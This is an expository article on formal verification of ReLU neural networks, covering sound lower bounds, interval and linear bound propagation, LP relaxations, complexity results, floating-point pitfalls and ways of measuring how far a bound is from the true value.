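# What polynomial-time neural network verifiers can promise: sound bounds without guaranteed tightness

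## The verification problem and the three answers a verifier can give

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Testing cannot settle this if, for example, each pixel of a photograph may change by a small amount, because there are far too many possible photographs to run through the network and any of them may produce a failure. This is a practical concern for image classifiers, since a change too slight for a person to notice can flip the label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A verifier is an algorithm that takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, and tries to establish whether the property holds throughout the region.

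Most fast verifiers compute a lower bound, a number that the network's output provably never falls below. No general theorem limits how far this bound may lie below the output's actual minimum, so a fast verifier can fail to prove a true property.

### Networks, regions and properties

A ReLU network builds its output from weighted sums and the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. In a network with ℓ layers, an input vector x passes through

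h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), …, f(x) = W_ℓ h_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ.

Training fixes the weight matrices W and the bias vectors b, and the verifier takes them as given. Each entry of a vector h is one neuron, and the layers between input and output are the hidden layers. The last layer has no ReLU, so the output can be negative. Because ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet, f is continuous, and it is linear on each of finitely many regions of the input space.

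The input region is usually a box, which gives each input coordinate a lower and an upper limit, or a norm ball, which contains every x within distance ε of a reference input x₀. Under the ℓ∞ norm, distance is the largest change in any single coordinate, so the ball is a box. The ℓ₂ norm measures straight-line distance, and the ℓ₁ norm sums the absolute changes across coordinates.

The property to prove is that f(x) > 0 for every x in the region. This looks narrow, but a good many requirements reduce to it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU neurons. One requirement was that the score for the advisory "clear of conflict" stay at or below 1500 whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The distance and speed limits define the region, and 1500 minus the score plays the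 part of f. (That requirement allows f to equal 0, as do many papers in the field. The two versions differ only when the lowest output is exactly 0.)

Classifier robustness takes the same form. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose it assigns x₀ to class c. It assigns every point in the ball around x₀ to c if, for every other class j, the margin f_c(x) − f_j(x) is above 0 throughout the ball. Each margin is also a ReLU network with one output. Its last layer is row c of the classifier's last weight matrix minus row j, with the biases subtracted in the same way, and its earlier layers are unchanged. A classifier with ten classes therefore requires solving nine verification problems per image.

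Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, point out that bounding the margin directly can give a better bound than bounding the two scores separately and subtracting. For example, if f_c = 5 + t and f_j = 4 + t, with t between −1 and 1, then f_c can be as low as 4 and f_j as high as 5. Subtracting these gives a lower bound of −1, although the margin f_c − f_j is always 1.

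### What a bound can settle

Write m for the true minimum, the smallest value that f takes over the region, and M for the true maximum. The property holds exactly when m > 0. A verifier rarely knows m. What it computes is a certified lower bound L, with a guarantee that L ≤ m, and where needed a certified upper bound U with M ≤ U. From the other side comes an attack, a search for an input in the region with a low output. The output A at the best input found is the attack value. Since A is a value the network really takes, m ≤ A. Together,

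L ≤ m ≤ A.

If L > 0, then m > 0 and the verifier can answer "verified". If A ≤ 0, the attack has found an input that breaks the property, and the answer is "falsified". L > 0 and A ≤ 0 can never both hold, so a program that reports both has a bug. One tool, ACT, uses this to check itself by running the network on sample inputs and looking for values outside its computed bounds.

In the remaining case, L ≤ 0 < A and the answer is "unknown". Suppose L = −0.4 and A = 0.3. The true minimum could be 0.25, which would mean the network is safe but the bound was too loose to show it. It could also be −0.2, which would mean a violating input exists but the attack missed it. The verifier returns "unknown" in both cases, so that answer is not evidence of safety or danger. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a problem with L ≤ 0 as open until someone refines the bound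 or finds a counterexample.

A verifier is sound if it never answers "verified" when the property is false. Similarly, a computed lower bound is sound if it is never above the true value, and an upper bound if it is never below it. A verifier is complete if it settles every instance correctly, given enough time. In the literature, soundness nearly always refers to the network as an exact function on real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, stress that a deployed network uses rounded arithmetic and so does not compute this function exactly.

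Their definition of completeness is also weaker than the one just given, requiring only that the verifier confirm every true property. A program that runs an attack and answers "verified" whenever the attack fails is unsound, but it is complete by this definition because the attack cannot find a bad input where none exists.

A verifier can be complete in the full sense for ReLU networks. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, always reaches true or false on such networks "given enough time", according to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). With a time limit, even a complete verifier may have to stop at "unknown".

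The scoring of that annual competition shows how the field weighs the three answers. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct "verified" or "falsified" earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns 0, and a wrong result loses 150. Guessing therefore gains points on average only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are correct.

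The organisers generally do not know the true answer. When tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation must prove it by supplying the violating input, which the organisers then run through the network. This is sensible because anyone can check a "falsified" answer by running the network once, whereas trusting a "verified" answer means trusting the mathematics and code behind the bound.

### The same question asked as a radius

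For robustness, one can also ask how large the ball can grow before the decision changes. The minimum adversarial distortion r₀ is the distance from x₀ to the nearest input that changes the decision, counting a tie between classes as a change. The ball of radius ε is safe exactly when ε < r₀. A certified radius r is a proven lower bound, r ≤ r₀, so no input closer than r changes the decision. A successful attack gives an upper bound on r₀, since every adversarial example is at least r₀ away from x₀.

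Bisection connects the two forms of the question by using checks at fixed radii to search for a larger safe radius. It starts with a radius known to be safe, such as 0, and a larger one at which the verifier fails. Each round runs the verifier at the midpoint, which becomes the new safe radius if the verifier returns "verified" and the new upper end otherwise. Ten rounds shrink the interval about a thousandfold and twenty about a millionfold, so the search takes only a modest number of verification runs.

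The procedure converges to r₀ if the verifier is complete. With an incomplete verifier, some of the failures are "unknown" results, so the upper end of the interval is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on r₀. The lower end is still a valid certified radius, but it may be far smaller than r₀.

Weng and colleagues give figures for all three quantities on a very small classifier of handwritten digits. Over 100 images, with a randomly chosen wrong class for each and distances in the ℓ∞ norm, their fast method certified an average radius of 0.0309. The exact distortion, which they computed with Reluplex, averaged 0.0777, and the best attack needed an average of 0.0806. The attack's figure was much closer to the exact value than the certified radius was. But the fast method ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, which could not handle digit classifiers with more than about 100 neurons.

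### How hard the exact question is

Better programming is unlikely to remove the reason Reluplex is slow. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. For a verifier, the input is the description of the network, the region and the property. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly in every case. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one.

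Deciding whether a region contains an input that violates the property is in NP, with the violating input as the certificate. Asking whether the property holds on the whole region swaps the yes and no answers, so that problem is in coNP.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and coNP-hard if the same holds for coNP. A polynomial-time algorithm for either kind of problem would prove that P = NP. Most complexity theorists think P ≠ NP, but the question is still open.

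The hardness claim for ReLU networks goes back to Katz and colleagues, who argued in an appendix that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. Their proof had gaps, which *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired. One gap was that a piece of the network meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 also accepted every value in between. Another was that the proof didn't show that a violating input can always be written down briefly enough to serve as a certificate.

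Sälzer and Lange also showed that the verification problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their construction starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each of the n variables, and it computes an output y as follows.

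- For each variable, add ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½). This sum is at most ½, and it reaches ½ only when xᵢ is 0 or 1.
- For each clause, subtract a ReLU that is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. For the clause above, that is ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)).

The output y is at most n/2, and it equals n/2 only at an input that encodes a satisfying assignment. The network f = n/2 − y is therefore positive on the whole box exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. A polynomial-time algorithm that always decided whether f > 0 on the whole box would thus decide 3-SAT.

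Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that verification with one hidden layer and one output is coNP-hard for every region that contains an open ball, however small, and for every fixed threshold on the output. The difficulty therefore does not depend on an awkward choice of region. Their proof starts with networks that have no biases, so scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor. If the output is positive anywhere, it is then also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin, and a suitable choice of biases moves the origin into the chosen region.

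Complete algorithms still exist. A verifier can go through the linear pieces of f one by one and solve an easy problem on each. But the number of pieces can grow like n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with d inputs and ℓ−1 hidden layers of at most n neurons each, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) note in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. With five inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, that expression is 10²⁰.

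This kind of hardness concerns the worst case. Many individual networks are easy to verify, and complete tools settle many of them. But unless P = NP, a sound verifier that always finishes in polynomial time must leave some instances unsettled. It also cannot always compute m exactly, since knowing m would settle the question. Whether it can guarantee a value close to m is a separate question with its own hardness results.

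### A network that is zero everywhere

A network with one input and three hidden neurons is enough to make the difference between m and L visible:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1 − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

For x ≥ 0, the last ReLU is 0, so the output is x − (x + 1) + 1 = 0. For x < 0, the first ReLU is 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so the output is −(x + 1) + 1 + x = 0. The network outputs 0 on the whole interval, so m = M = 0, and "output above 0" is false at every point.

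If we add a small constant δ > 0 to the output, the true minimum becomes δ and the property becomes true, however small δ is. A verifier can confirm the property only if its lower bound for the original f is above −δ. Whether the bound is that tight depends on how much of the cancellation between the three neurons its bounding method accounts for.

A verifier can be sound while ignoring the network altogether. It could return L = −∞ every time, or r = 0 when asked for a radius. Both are valid bounds on any network, and no method is faster, but such a verifier would never prove anything. Soundness and speed are therefore not enough to make a verifier useful.

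## How bound propagation works and what its soundness proof establishes

A fast verifier bounds a network's output by passing a description of the whole input region through the layers. The exact set of outputs after a few ReLU layers can have an enormous number of faces, so the verifier uses a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains every value the network can produce. The minimum over this set is never higher than the network's true minimum, though it may be lower. The methods below differ in how much larger their sets are and in how long the minimisation takes.

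All of them need bounds on each ReLU's input. Let y be that input, and let l and u be computed numbers with l ≤ y ≤ u throughout the region. If l ≥ 0, then ReLU(y) = y, and if u ≤ 0, then ReLU(y) = 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it as a linear function. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, because the bounds don't determine which of the two pieces applies.

### Intervals

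Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps one interval per neuron and nothing else. Suppose each value hⱼ in a layer lies within rⱼ of a centre cⱼ. The next layer computes yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhⱼ + bᵢ, which is largest when every hⱼ with a positive weight sits at its upper end and every hⱼ with a negative weight at its lower end. The new interval therefore has

centre Σⱼ Wᵢⱼcⱼ + bᵢ and radius Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ.

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The verifier repeats the two steps until it reaches the output. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that this takes about as much computation as running the network twice. For ℓ layers of n neurons, that is on the order of ℓn² multiplications.

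The small network from the previous section,

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1 − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1,

outputs 0 everywhere. IBP puts the three ReLU inputs in [−1, 1], [0, 2] and [−1, 1], and the three ReLU outputs in [0, 1], [0, 2] and [0, 1]. The lowest combination is 0 − 2 + 1 − 1 = −2, and the highest is 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 2. IBP therefore returns [−2, 2].

A value of −2 would require the second ReLU to output 2, which happens only at x = 1, and the third to output 1, which happens only at x = −1. IBP cannot rule out this impossible combination because it keeps only the range of each neuron, not the fact that all three depend on the same x.

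### Straight lines in place of ReLUs

Linear bound propagation keeps that dependence by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input. Over an interval with l < 0 < u, the graph of ReLU lies below the line that joins its two end points, (l, 0) and (u, u). It lies above any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1. So

αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

A verifier uses these lines in a procedure called backward substitution:

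1. It starts from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons plus a constant.
2. To get a lower bound, it replaces each unstable neuron that has a positive coefficient by the neuron's lower line, and each one with a negative coefficient by its upper line. Stable neurons become y or 0, with no loss.
3. It writes each y as a weighted sum of the layer before, collects terms and repeats step 2, until only the input x is left.

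The result is an inequality f(x) ≥ a·x + c that holds on the whole region. On a ball of radius ε around x₀, the smallest value of the right-hand side is a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a's coefficients for an ℓ∞ ball and the Euclidean length of a for an ℓ₂ ball. The same steps with the two lines exchanged give an upper bound.

Backward substitution uses the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron, so the verifier must compute these first. It treats each neuron in turn as if it were the output, starting with the first layer, where no ReLU lies between the input and the neuron.

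*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), by Zhang, Weng and colleagues, gives a running time of O(ℓ²n³) for its version, CROWN, on a network of ℓ layers with n neurons each. Each layer needs its own pass, which multiplies up to ℓ matrices, and each multiplication takes on the order of n³ operations. CROWN bounded networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. DeepPoly, which another group published in 2019, amounts to the same computation.

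In the running example, x + 1 is never negative, so ReLU(x + 1) = x + 1 and

f(x) = ReLU(x) − x − ReLU(−x).

The first ReLU has a positive coefficient, so αx replaces it. The last one has a negative coefficient, and its input −x lies in [−1, 1], so the upper line (1 − x)/2 replaces it. This gives

f(x) ≥ αx − x − (1 − x)/2 = (α − ½)x − ½.

The minimum over [−1, 1] is L = −½ − |α − ½|. The certified lower bound is −1 when α = 0 or α = 1, and −½ when α = ½. By symmetry, the corresponding upper bounds are 1 and ½.

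The slope α strongly affects the bound, and early methods set it by a fixed rule. Fast-Lin, which Weng and colleagues compared with Reluplex, makes the two lines parallel by setting α = u/(u − l). CROWN sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. In the example, u = |l|, so CROWN uses α = 1 and gets a bound of −1, while Fast-Lin gets a tighter bound of −½. But CROWN did better on trained networks. Zhang and colleagues found that its certified radii were 19 to 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on a four-layer digit classifier and 26% larger on a seven-layer classifier of small colour photographs, at about twice the running time.

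A linear bound can even be looser than an interval bound. For the one-neuron network ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], IBP returns the exact minimum, 0, whereas a lower line with α = 1 gives −1 because it falls below zero for negative x, where ReLU stays at 0.

### The triangle program

Linear bound propagation commits to one lower line per neuron before it knows where in the region the minimum will fall. A linear program, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, can use both lower edges of the ReLU at once. For each unstable neuron it has a variable h in place of ReLU(y), with three constraints:

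h ≥ 0, h ≥ y, h ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

These define the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU over the interval. The program consists of this triangle relaxation and the exact equations for the weighted sums.

For the running example, let s stand for ReLU(x) and t for ReLU(−x). The program minimises s − t − x subject to

s ≥ 0, s ≥ x, s ≤ (1 + x)/2, t ≥ 0, t ≥ −x, t ≤ (1 − x)/2.

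For a given x, the objective is smallest when s is as small as allowed and t is as large as allowed, which gives max(0, x) − x/2 − ½. This is lowest at x = 0, where s = 0 and t = ½, so the minimum is −½. The maximum is ½, also at x = 0, where s = ½ and t = 0. The triangle program therefore gives the bounds [−½, ½] for a network whose output is always 0.

At x = 0 both ReLUs have input 0 and output 0. But each triangle has a height of ½ at that point, so the program allows s and t to take any values between 0 and ½ independently. In the real network, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x for every x. If we add the equation s − t = x to the program, the objective s − t − x becomes 0 and both bounds become exact. The entire remaining error therefore comes from treating the two neurons as if they could vary independently. No other convex relaxation of a single ReLU would remove it, because the triangle is already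 the smallest and the missing equation involves both neurons.

The height of a triangle at y = 0 is u|l|/(u + |l|), so it grows with the interval. Widening [−1, 1] to [−2, 2] doubles the height from ½ to 1. Loose intervals in an early layer make that layer's triangles taller, which loosens the intervals in the next layer, and so on through the network.

Linear programs can also be solved in polynomial time, but in practice this method is much slower than substitution. On a two-layer digit classifier with 1,024 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues measured 0.16 seconds per image for Fast-Lin and 20.8 seconds for a linear program under the ℓ∞ norm. The linear program's certified radius was about 10% larger. For an ℓ₂ ball, the linear program took 195 seconds, roughly 1,500 times as long as Fast-Lin.

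They also ran the most thorough version, which solves linear programs for every hidden neuron's interval as well, on the very small classifier for which they knew the exact distortion. It certified an average radius only about 3% larger than Fast-Lin's and less than half the exact distortion. On that network, nearly all the looseness came from the triangles rather than from Fast-Lin's faster handling of them.

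### Optimising the slopes

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the slopes that give the best one. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) turned this search into a method now known as α-CROWN. They note, citing an earlier result by Salman and colleagues, that the best slopes yield the same bound as the triangle program when both start from the same intervals for the hidden neurons. This is why linear bound propagation with α = ½ could reach the triangle program's value in the example.

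In the notation used here, the problem is to find

L = max over α of min over x of (a(α)·x + c(α)),

where each unstable neuron has its own slope. The inner minimum has the closed form given above. For the outer maximum, as LeCates and Wu (2026) describe in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, verifiers take gradient steps on the slopes and move any slope that leaves [0, 1] back to the nearest end. In the example, L = −½ − |α − ½|, and the steps lead to α = ½ from any starting point.

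Every gradient step repeats the backward substitution, so twenty steps take at least twenty times as much computation as plain CROWN. The search may not find the best slopes, because the problem is not concave in general and gradient steps can stall. The bounds are still sound, because the slopes at which the search stops are valid.

α-CROWN can also beat a triangle program. The slopes influence the intervals of the hidden neurons, and if the search adjusts these as well, the triangles shrink, whereas a program that takes its intervals as given must keep them. This is expensive when a verifier has to bound many subproblems, because hidden neurons outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. Zhou and colleagues report that existing tools therefore usually compute the hidden intervals once and hold them fixed.

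These engineering choices affect the results. LeCates and Wu compared their program Luna with the most widely used implementation of α-CROWN, giving both the same number of steps and the same step size. The average widths of the output intervals were nearly the same on most of the eleven benchmark sets, but on one set Luna's average was 43.4 and the other tool's was 48.5. Neither program's output shows how much of that width the networks' actual outputs cover.

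### Why the bounds are sound

The soundness proof for linear bound propagation uses induction over the layers to show that, for every x in the region, every hidden neuron's input lies inside its computed interval.

In the first layer, each neuron's input is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x plus a constant. The closed form gives the exact minimum and maximum of this input over the region, so the claim holds.

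Now suppose the claim holds for every layer before layer k, and take a neuron in layer k with input y(x). This input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's ReLU outputs. By assumption, the input of each of those ReLUs lies in its interval, so its output lies between its two lines. Replacing each output with its lower line if its coefficient is positive, or its upper line if its coefficient is negative, therefore cannot raise the sum. Writing the ReLU inputs in terms of the layer before leaves the sum unchanged. Repeating these steps back to the input gives y(x) ≥ a·x + c for every x in the region. Since l is the minimum of the right-hand side over the region, y(x) ≥ l. The same argument with the lines exchanged proves y(x) ≤ u.

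The output is also a weighted sum, so the same argument gives L ≤ f(x) for every x in the region, and hence L ≤ m.

For IBP, the induction is the same, with intervals in place of lines. For the triangle program, if the intervals are valid, every real run of the network satisfies all the constraints. The program therefore minimises over a set that includes every real run, so its minimum cannot exceed m. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, state this as a lemma for any relaxation that contains the network's true behaviour.

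Each inequality in these proofs is one-sided. The induction requires the lower line to stay below the ReLU, but the line can be any distance below it. If a programmer lowered every lower line by 1,000, the same proof would still hold. A soundness proof therefore establishes that L ≤ m but does not limit how large m − L can be.

### What can be proved about the gap

Some general statements about the gap do hold, though none of them gives a useful limit for a typical instance.

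If no neuron is unstable, linear bound propagation and the triangle program are exact because every replacement is an equality. On the region, f is then a linear function plus a constant, and the closed form gives its true minimum.

IBP has no such guarantee. Consider a network with two neurons per layer, in which each layer computes (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2 and then adds a bias large enough to keep every ReLU input positive, so all the neurons are stable. Two such layers in a row return the original values plus constants, so after 20 layers the first value is x₁ plus a constant, and it changes by at most ε when each input does. But the absolute weights in each row add up to √2, so IBP multiplies the radius by √2 in every layer and ends with a radius of 1,024ε, when the true radius is ε.

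The radius formula also gives a limit on IBP's gap in advance. ReLU never widens an interval, so for an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε the width U − L is at most

2ε·|W_ℓ|⋯|W₂||W₁|·1,

where |W| is the matrix of absolute weights and the final 1 is a vector of ones. Since m cannot exceed U, the gap m − L obeys the same limit. In the running example the product is 3 and ε = 1, so the limit is 6, while IBP's actual width is 4 and the gap is 2. For deep networks the limit can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and the 20-layer network shows that IBP's width can actually reach it.

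The limit is proportional to ε, so for a fixed network IBP's gap shrinks to 0 as the region shrinks. The gap for linear bounds also shrinks to 0. An unstable neuron's upper and lower lines are furthest apart at one end of its input interval, where the distance is α|l| or (1 − α)u. Both are less than the interval's width, u − l, which shrinks with ε. If no ReLU input is exactly 0 at x₀, every neuron becomes stable once the region is small enough, and linear bounds are then exact.

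This explains why splitting a region into smaller pieces can improve a bound. It does not help much with a single bound on the whole region, because the user chooses the region's size, ε, to cover the disturbances that matter, and many neurons may be unstable at that size.

How loose the bounds are also depends on the network. IBP gives loose bounds on networks trained in the ordinary way, but Gowal and colleagues obtained much tighter ones by training networks specifically to have good IBP bounds. The soundness proof does not imply this tightness, which is a property of those particular networks.

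### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the verifier calculates without rounding error, that the formulas describe the network that will run, and that the property being verified is the one people care about.

Computers store most numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation. A verifier can protect its own calculation from rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, but many leading tools skip this step. LeCates and Wu state that Luna, like other state-of-the-art tools, is sound "modulo floating-point rounding".

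Careful rounding inside the verifier does not remove the second assumption, because the deployed network rounds too. The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of the terms. In the common 64-bit format, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, but computing 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order in which a deployed network adds terms can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs it processes together.

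Szász and colleagues showed that interval arithmetic with outward rounding always produces an interval containing the exact real value. The interval also contains the deployed network's value if the verifier uses the same number format and adds in the same order. But if the deployed network may add in any order, then for some sums an interval computed in one order misses a value that another order produces. CROWN and DeepPoly have the same problem because their last step is also a floating-point sum. A verifier could cover every order if it could find the order that gives the smallest result, but Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

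They then built networks to exploit the discrepancy. One, a digit classifier, contained a neuron that outputs 0 in one number format and 1 in a more precise one, and one of those values scrambles the predictions. The classifier was right on 98.11% of test images in one format and 0.11% in the other. They tried eight verifiers in ten configurations, giving each a version whose bad behaviour appears in a format other than the verifier's own, and all of them missed it.

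An attacker had to plant that neuron, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary networks go wrong. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested both cases. The certifier bounds how fast the margin between two classes can change, and certifies an image if the margin exceeds that bound times ε. It computes in exact arithmetic and its code is formally verified, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. Murray found false certificates for three ordinarily trained image classifiers running in the 32-bit format, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. An attack on the certified test images found none at the radii normally used for these models, 0.141 to 0.3.

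The result changed when Murray added a bias of one million to each neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect again in the output layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The altered classifier still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the attack found a nearby image that the network classified differently. On a similarly altered classifier of colour photographs, the attack found violations of 370 certificates, or 7.9%. These are minimum counts, because the attack can miss violations.

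A verifier can account for the deployed network's rounding by loosening its bounds, as GPUPoly, an implementation of DeepPoly for graphics processors, does. On Murray's five image classifiers, GPUPoly lost no certificates from this accounting in the 64-bit format. In the 32-bit format, on the colour photographs, the share of test images that were both certified and correctly classified fell from 41.26% to 0.02%, or to 3% under a more lenient accounting. With Murray's own method, the same share fell from 35.95% to 27.52%, and the losses on the other four classifiers were very small. The loss thus depends heavily on how a verifier adds up the possible errors.

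*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the file formats used to exchange networks also leave out details that such an analysis needs. It describes writing the network as a program instead, usually in C, and verifying the program. This brings the model closer to what actually runs, but Murray notes that the available program verifiers can still handle only small networks.

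Improving a verifier's arithmetic does not help if the property it checks is badly chosen. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label satisfies the robustness property at every radius, and a sound verifier would be right to certify it. Murray therefore counts only images that the network also classifies correctly.

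## Additive, multiplicative and range-relative error

A soundness proof does not limit the distance m − L, so a claim that a bound is tight needs a separate statement about its size. There are several ways to measure this distance, and they can give very different results for the same bound.

### Definitions

An additive error limit is a number η, in the same units as the output, such that m − L ≤ η for a lower bound or U − M ≤ η for an upper bound. For the aircraft network, whose "clear of conflict" score must stay at or below 1500, η = 5 means that the certified maximum is at most five points above the highest score the network actually gives.

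A multiplicative ratio is a number α ≥ 1 such that U ≤ αM for an upper bound, or m ≤ αL for a lower bound. It makes sense only for a quantity that cannot be negative, and a classification margin can have either sign. If m = 0.1, for example, the bound L = −0.1 gives m/L = −1, and the much looser bound L = −10 gives m/L = −0.01, so no simple rule about the quotient identifies the better bound. A ratio limit also requires an exact answer when M = 0, because U ≤ αM then forces U = 0 for every α.

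One non-negative quantity is the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which a network's output changes with its input anywhere in a region. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, computed it exactly for small networks and measured the overestimates from faster methods. On networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, Fast-Lip, a method by Weng and colleagues, was 63% too high on average, a ratio of 1.63. LipSDP, which uses semidefinite programming, was 114% too high. On networks trained on synthetic data, Fast-Lip was 388% too high and LipSDP only 39%. The ratio therefore depends on the network and region as well as on the method.

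Range-relative error is the gap divided by the length of the true output range:

(m − L)/(M − m) for a lower bound, (U − M)/(M − m) for an upper bound.

A value of 0.1 means the bound lies outside the true range by a tenth of the range's length. If the output is constant on the region, M − m = 0 and the error is undefined.

All these definitions involve m or M, which the user rarely knows, but attacks can provide upper limits on the errors. Let A and B be the lowest and highest outputs that an attack has found in the region. Since m ≤ A and B ≤ M, the gap m − L is at most A − L, and the range-relative error is at most (A − L)/(B − A) if B > A. When L > 0, the ratio m/L is at most A/L. These limits are available only after the computation and apply to a single instance, whereas a guarantee would have to hold in advance for every instance.

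### Two changes that should not matter

Adding 10 to both a network's output and its safety threshold doesn't change the safety question. Neither does multiplying the last layer's weights and bias, along with the threshold, by 100. In a classifier, the corresponding changes are adding the same constant to every class score or multiplying every score by the same positive constant, neither of which affects which class has the highest score.

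Shifting or scaling the network's output shifts or scales the certified bounds equally. In Weng and colleagues' formula for Fast-Lin, the final bias is a separate term, so adding 10 to it raises L by exactly 10. Multiplying the last layer by 100 multiplies every coefficient in the backward substitution by 100. The signs stay the same, so the verifier uses the same bounding lines, and L is also multiplied by 100. Interval bound propagation and the triangle program behave the same way, as does α-CROWN with optimal slopes. If α-CROWN's search takes only a few gradient steps with a fixed step size, it may stop at different slopes after scaling, because the gradients are larger too.

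The running example, f, outputs 0 everywhere on [−1, 1], and its best bound from the triangle program is L = −½. Its range is 0, so it has no range-relative error. A slight tilt fixes this:

g(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.99·ReLU(x + 1) + 0.99 − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

This works out to g(x) = 0.01x, so m = −0.01 and M = 0.01. The triangle program minimises |x|/2 − ½ + 0.01x, which is lowest at x = 0, so L is still −½. The gap between L and the true minimum is 0.49, which is 24.5 times the range of 0.02. Moving the slope closer to zero would make this ratio arbitrarily large.

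| Output | m | L | Gap m − L | Ratio m/L | Range-relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | undefined | undefined |
| f + 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | undefined |
| f + 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.05 | undefined |
| 100(f + 1) | 100 | 50 | 50 | 2 | undefined |
| g | −0.01 | −0.5 | 0.49 | undefined | 24.5 |
| g + 10 | 9.99 | 9.5 | 0.49 | 1.05 | 24.5 |
| 100(g + 10) | 999 | 950 | 49 | 1.05 | 24.5 |

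Adding a constant changes the ratio but not the gap, and multiplying by a constant does the reverse. The range-relative error stays at 24.5 in both cases, because addition changes neither the gap nor the range and multiplication scales both by the same factor.

Adding a large constant to a function can therefore make the ratio look good. IBP's bound for f is −2, the worst of those computed earlier, but its ratio for f + 1000 is 1000/998, or about 1.002.

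Additive limits have a similar weakness. If a verifier guaranteed a gap of at most 1 on every network, a user could multiply the last layer by 1,000, run the verifier and divide the result by 1,000 to get a gap of at most 0.001. An additive guarantee for all networks is therefore a guarantee of arbitrary precision, unless the scale of the output is fixed. Complexity theorists, who study which errors a fast verifier could guarantee, often fix the scale in the problem statement. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, consider additive errors below ¼ for networks whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, also work with a constant additive gap. Froese and colleagues, by contrast, ask about approximating a network's maximum within any multiplicative factor.

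### Why optimisation divides by the range

The range-relative measure is older than neural network verification and comes from nonlinear programming, the study of minimising or maximising curved functions under constraints, where constants caused the same problem.

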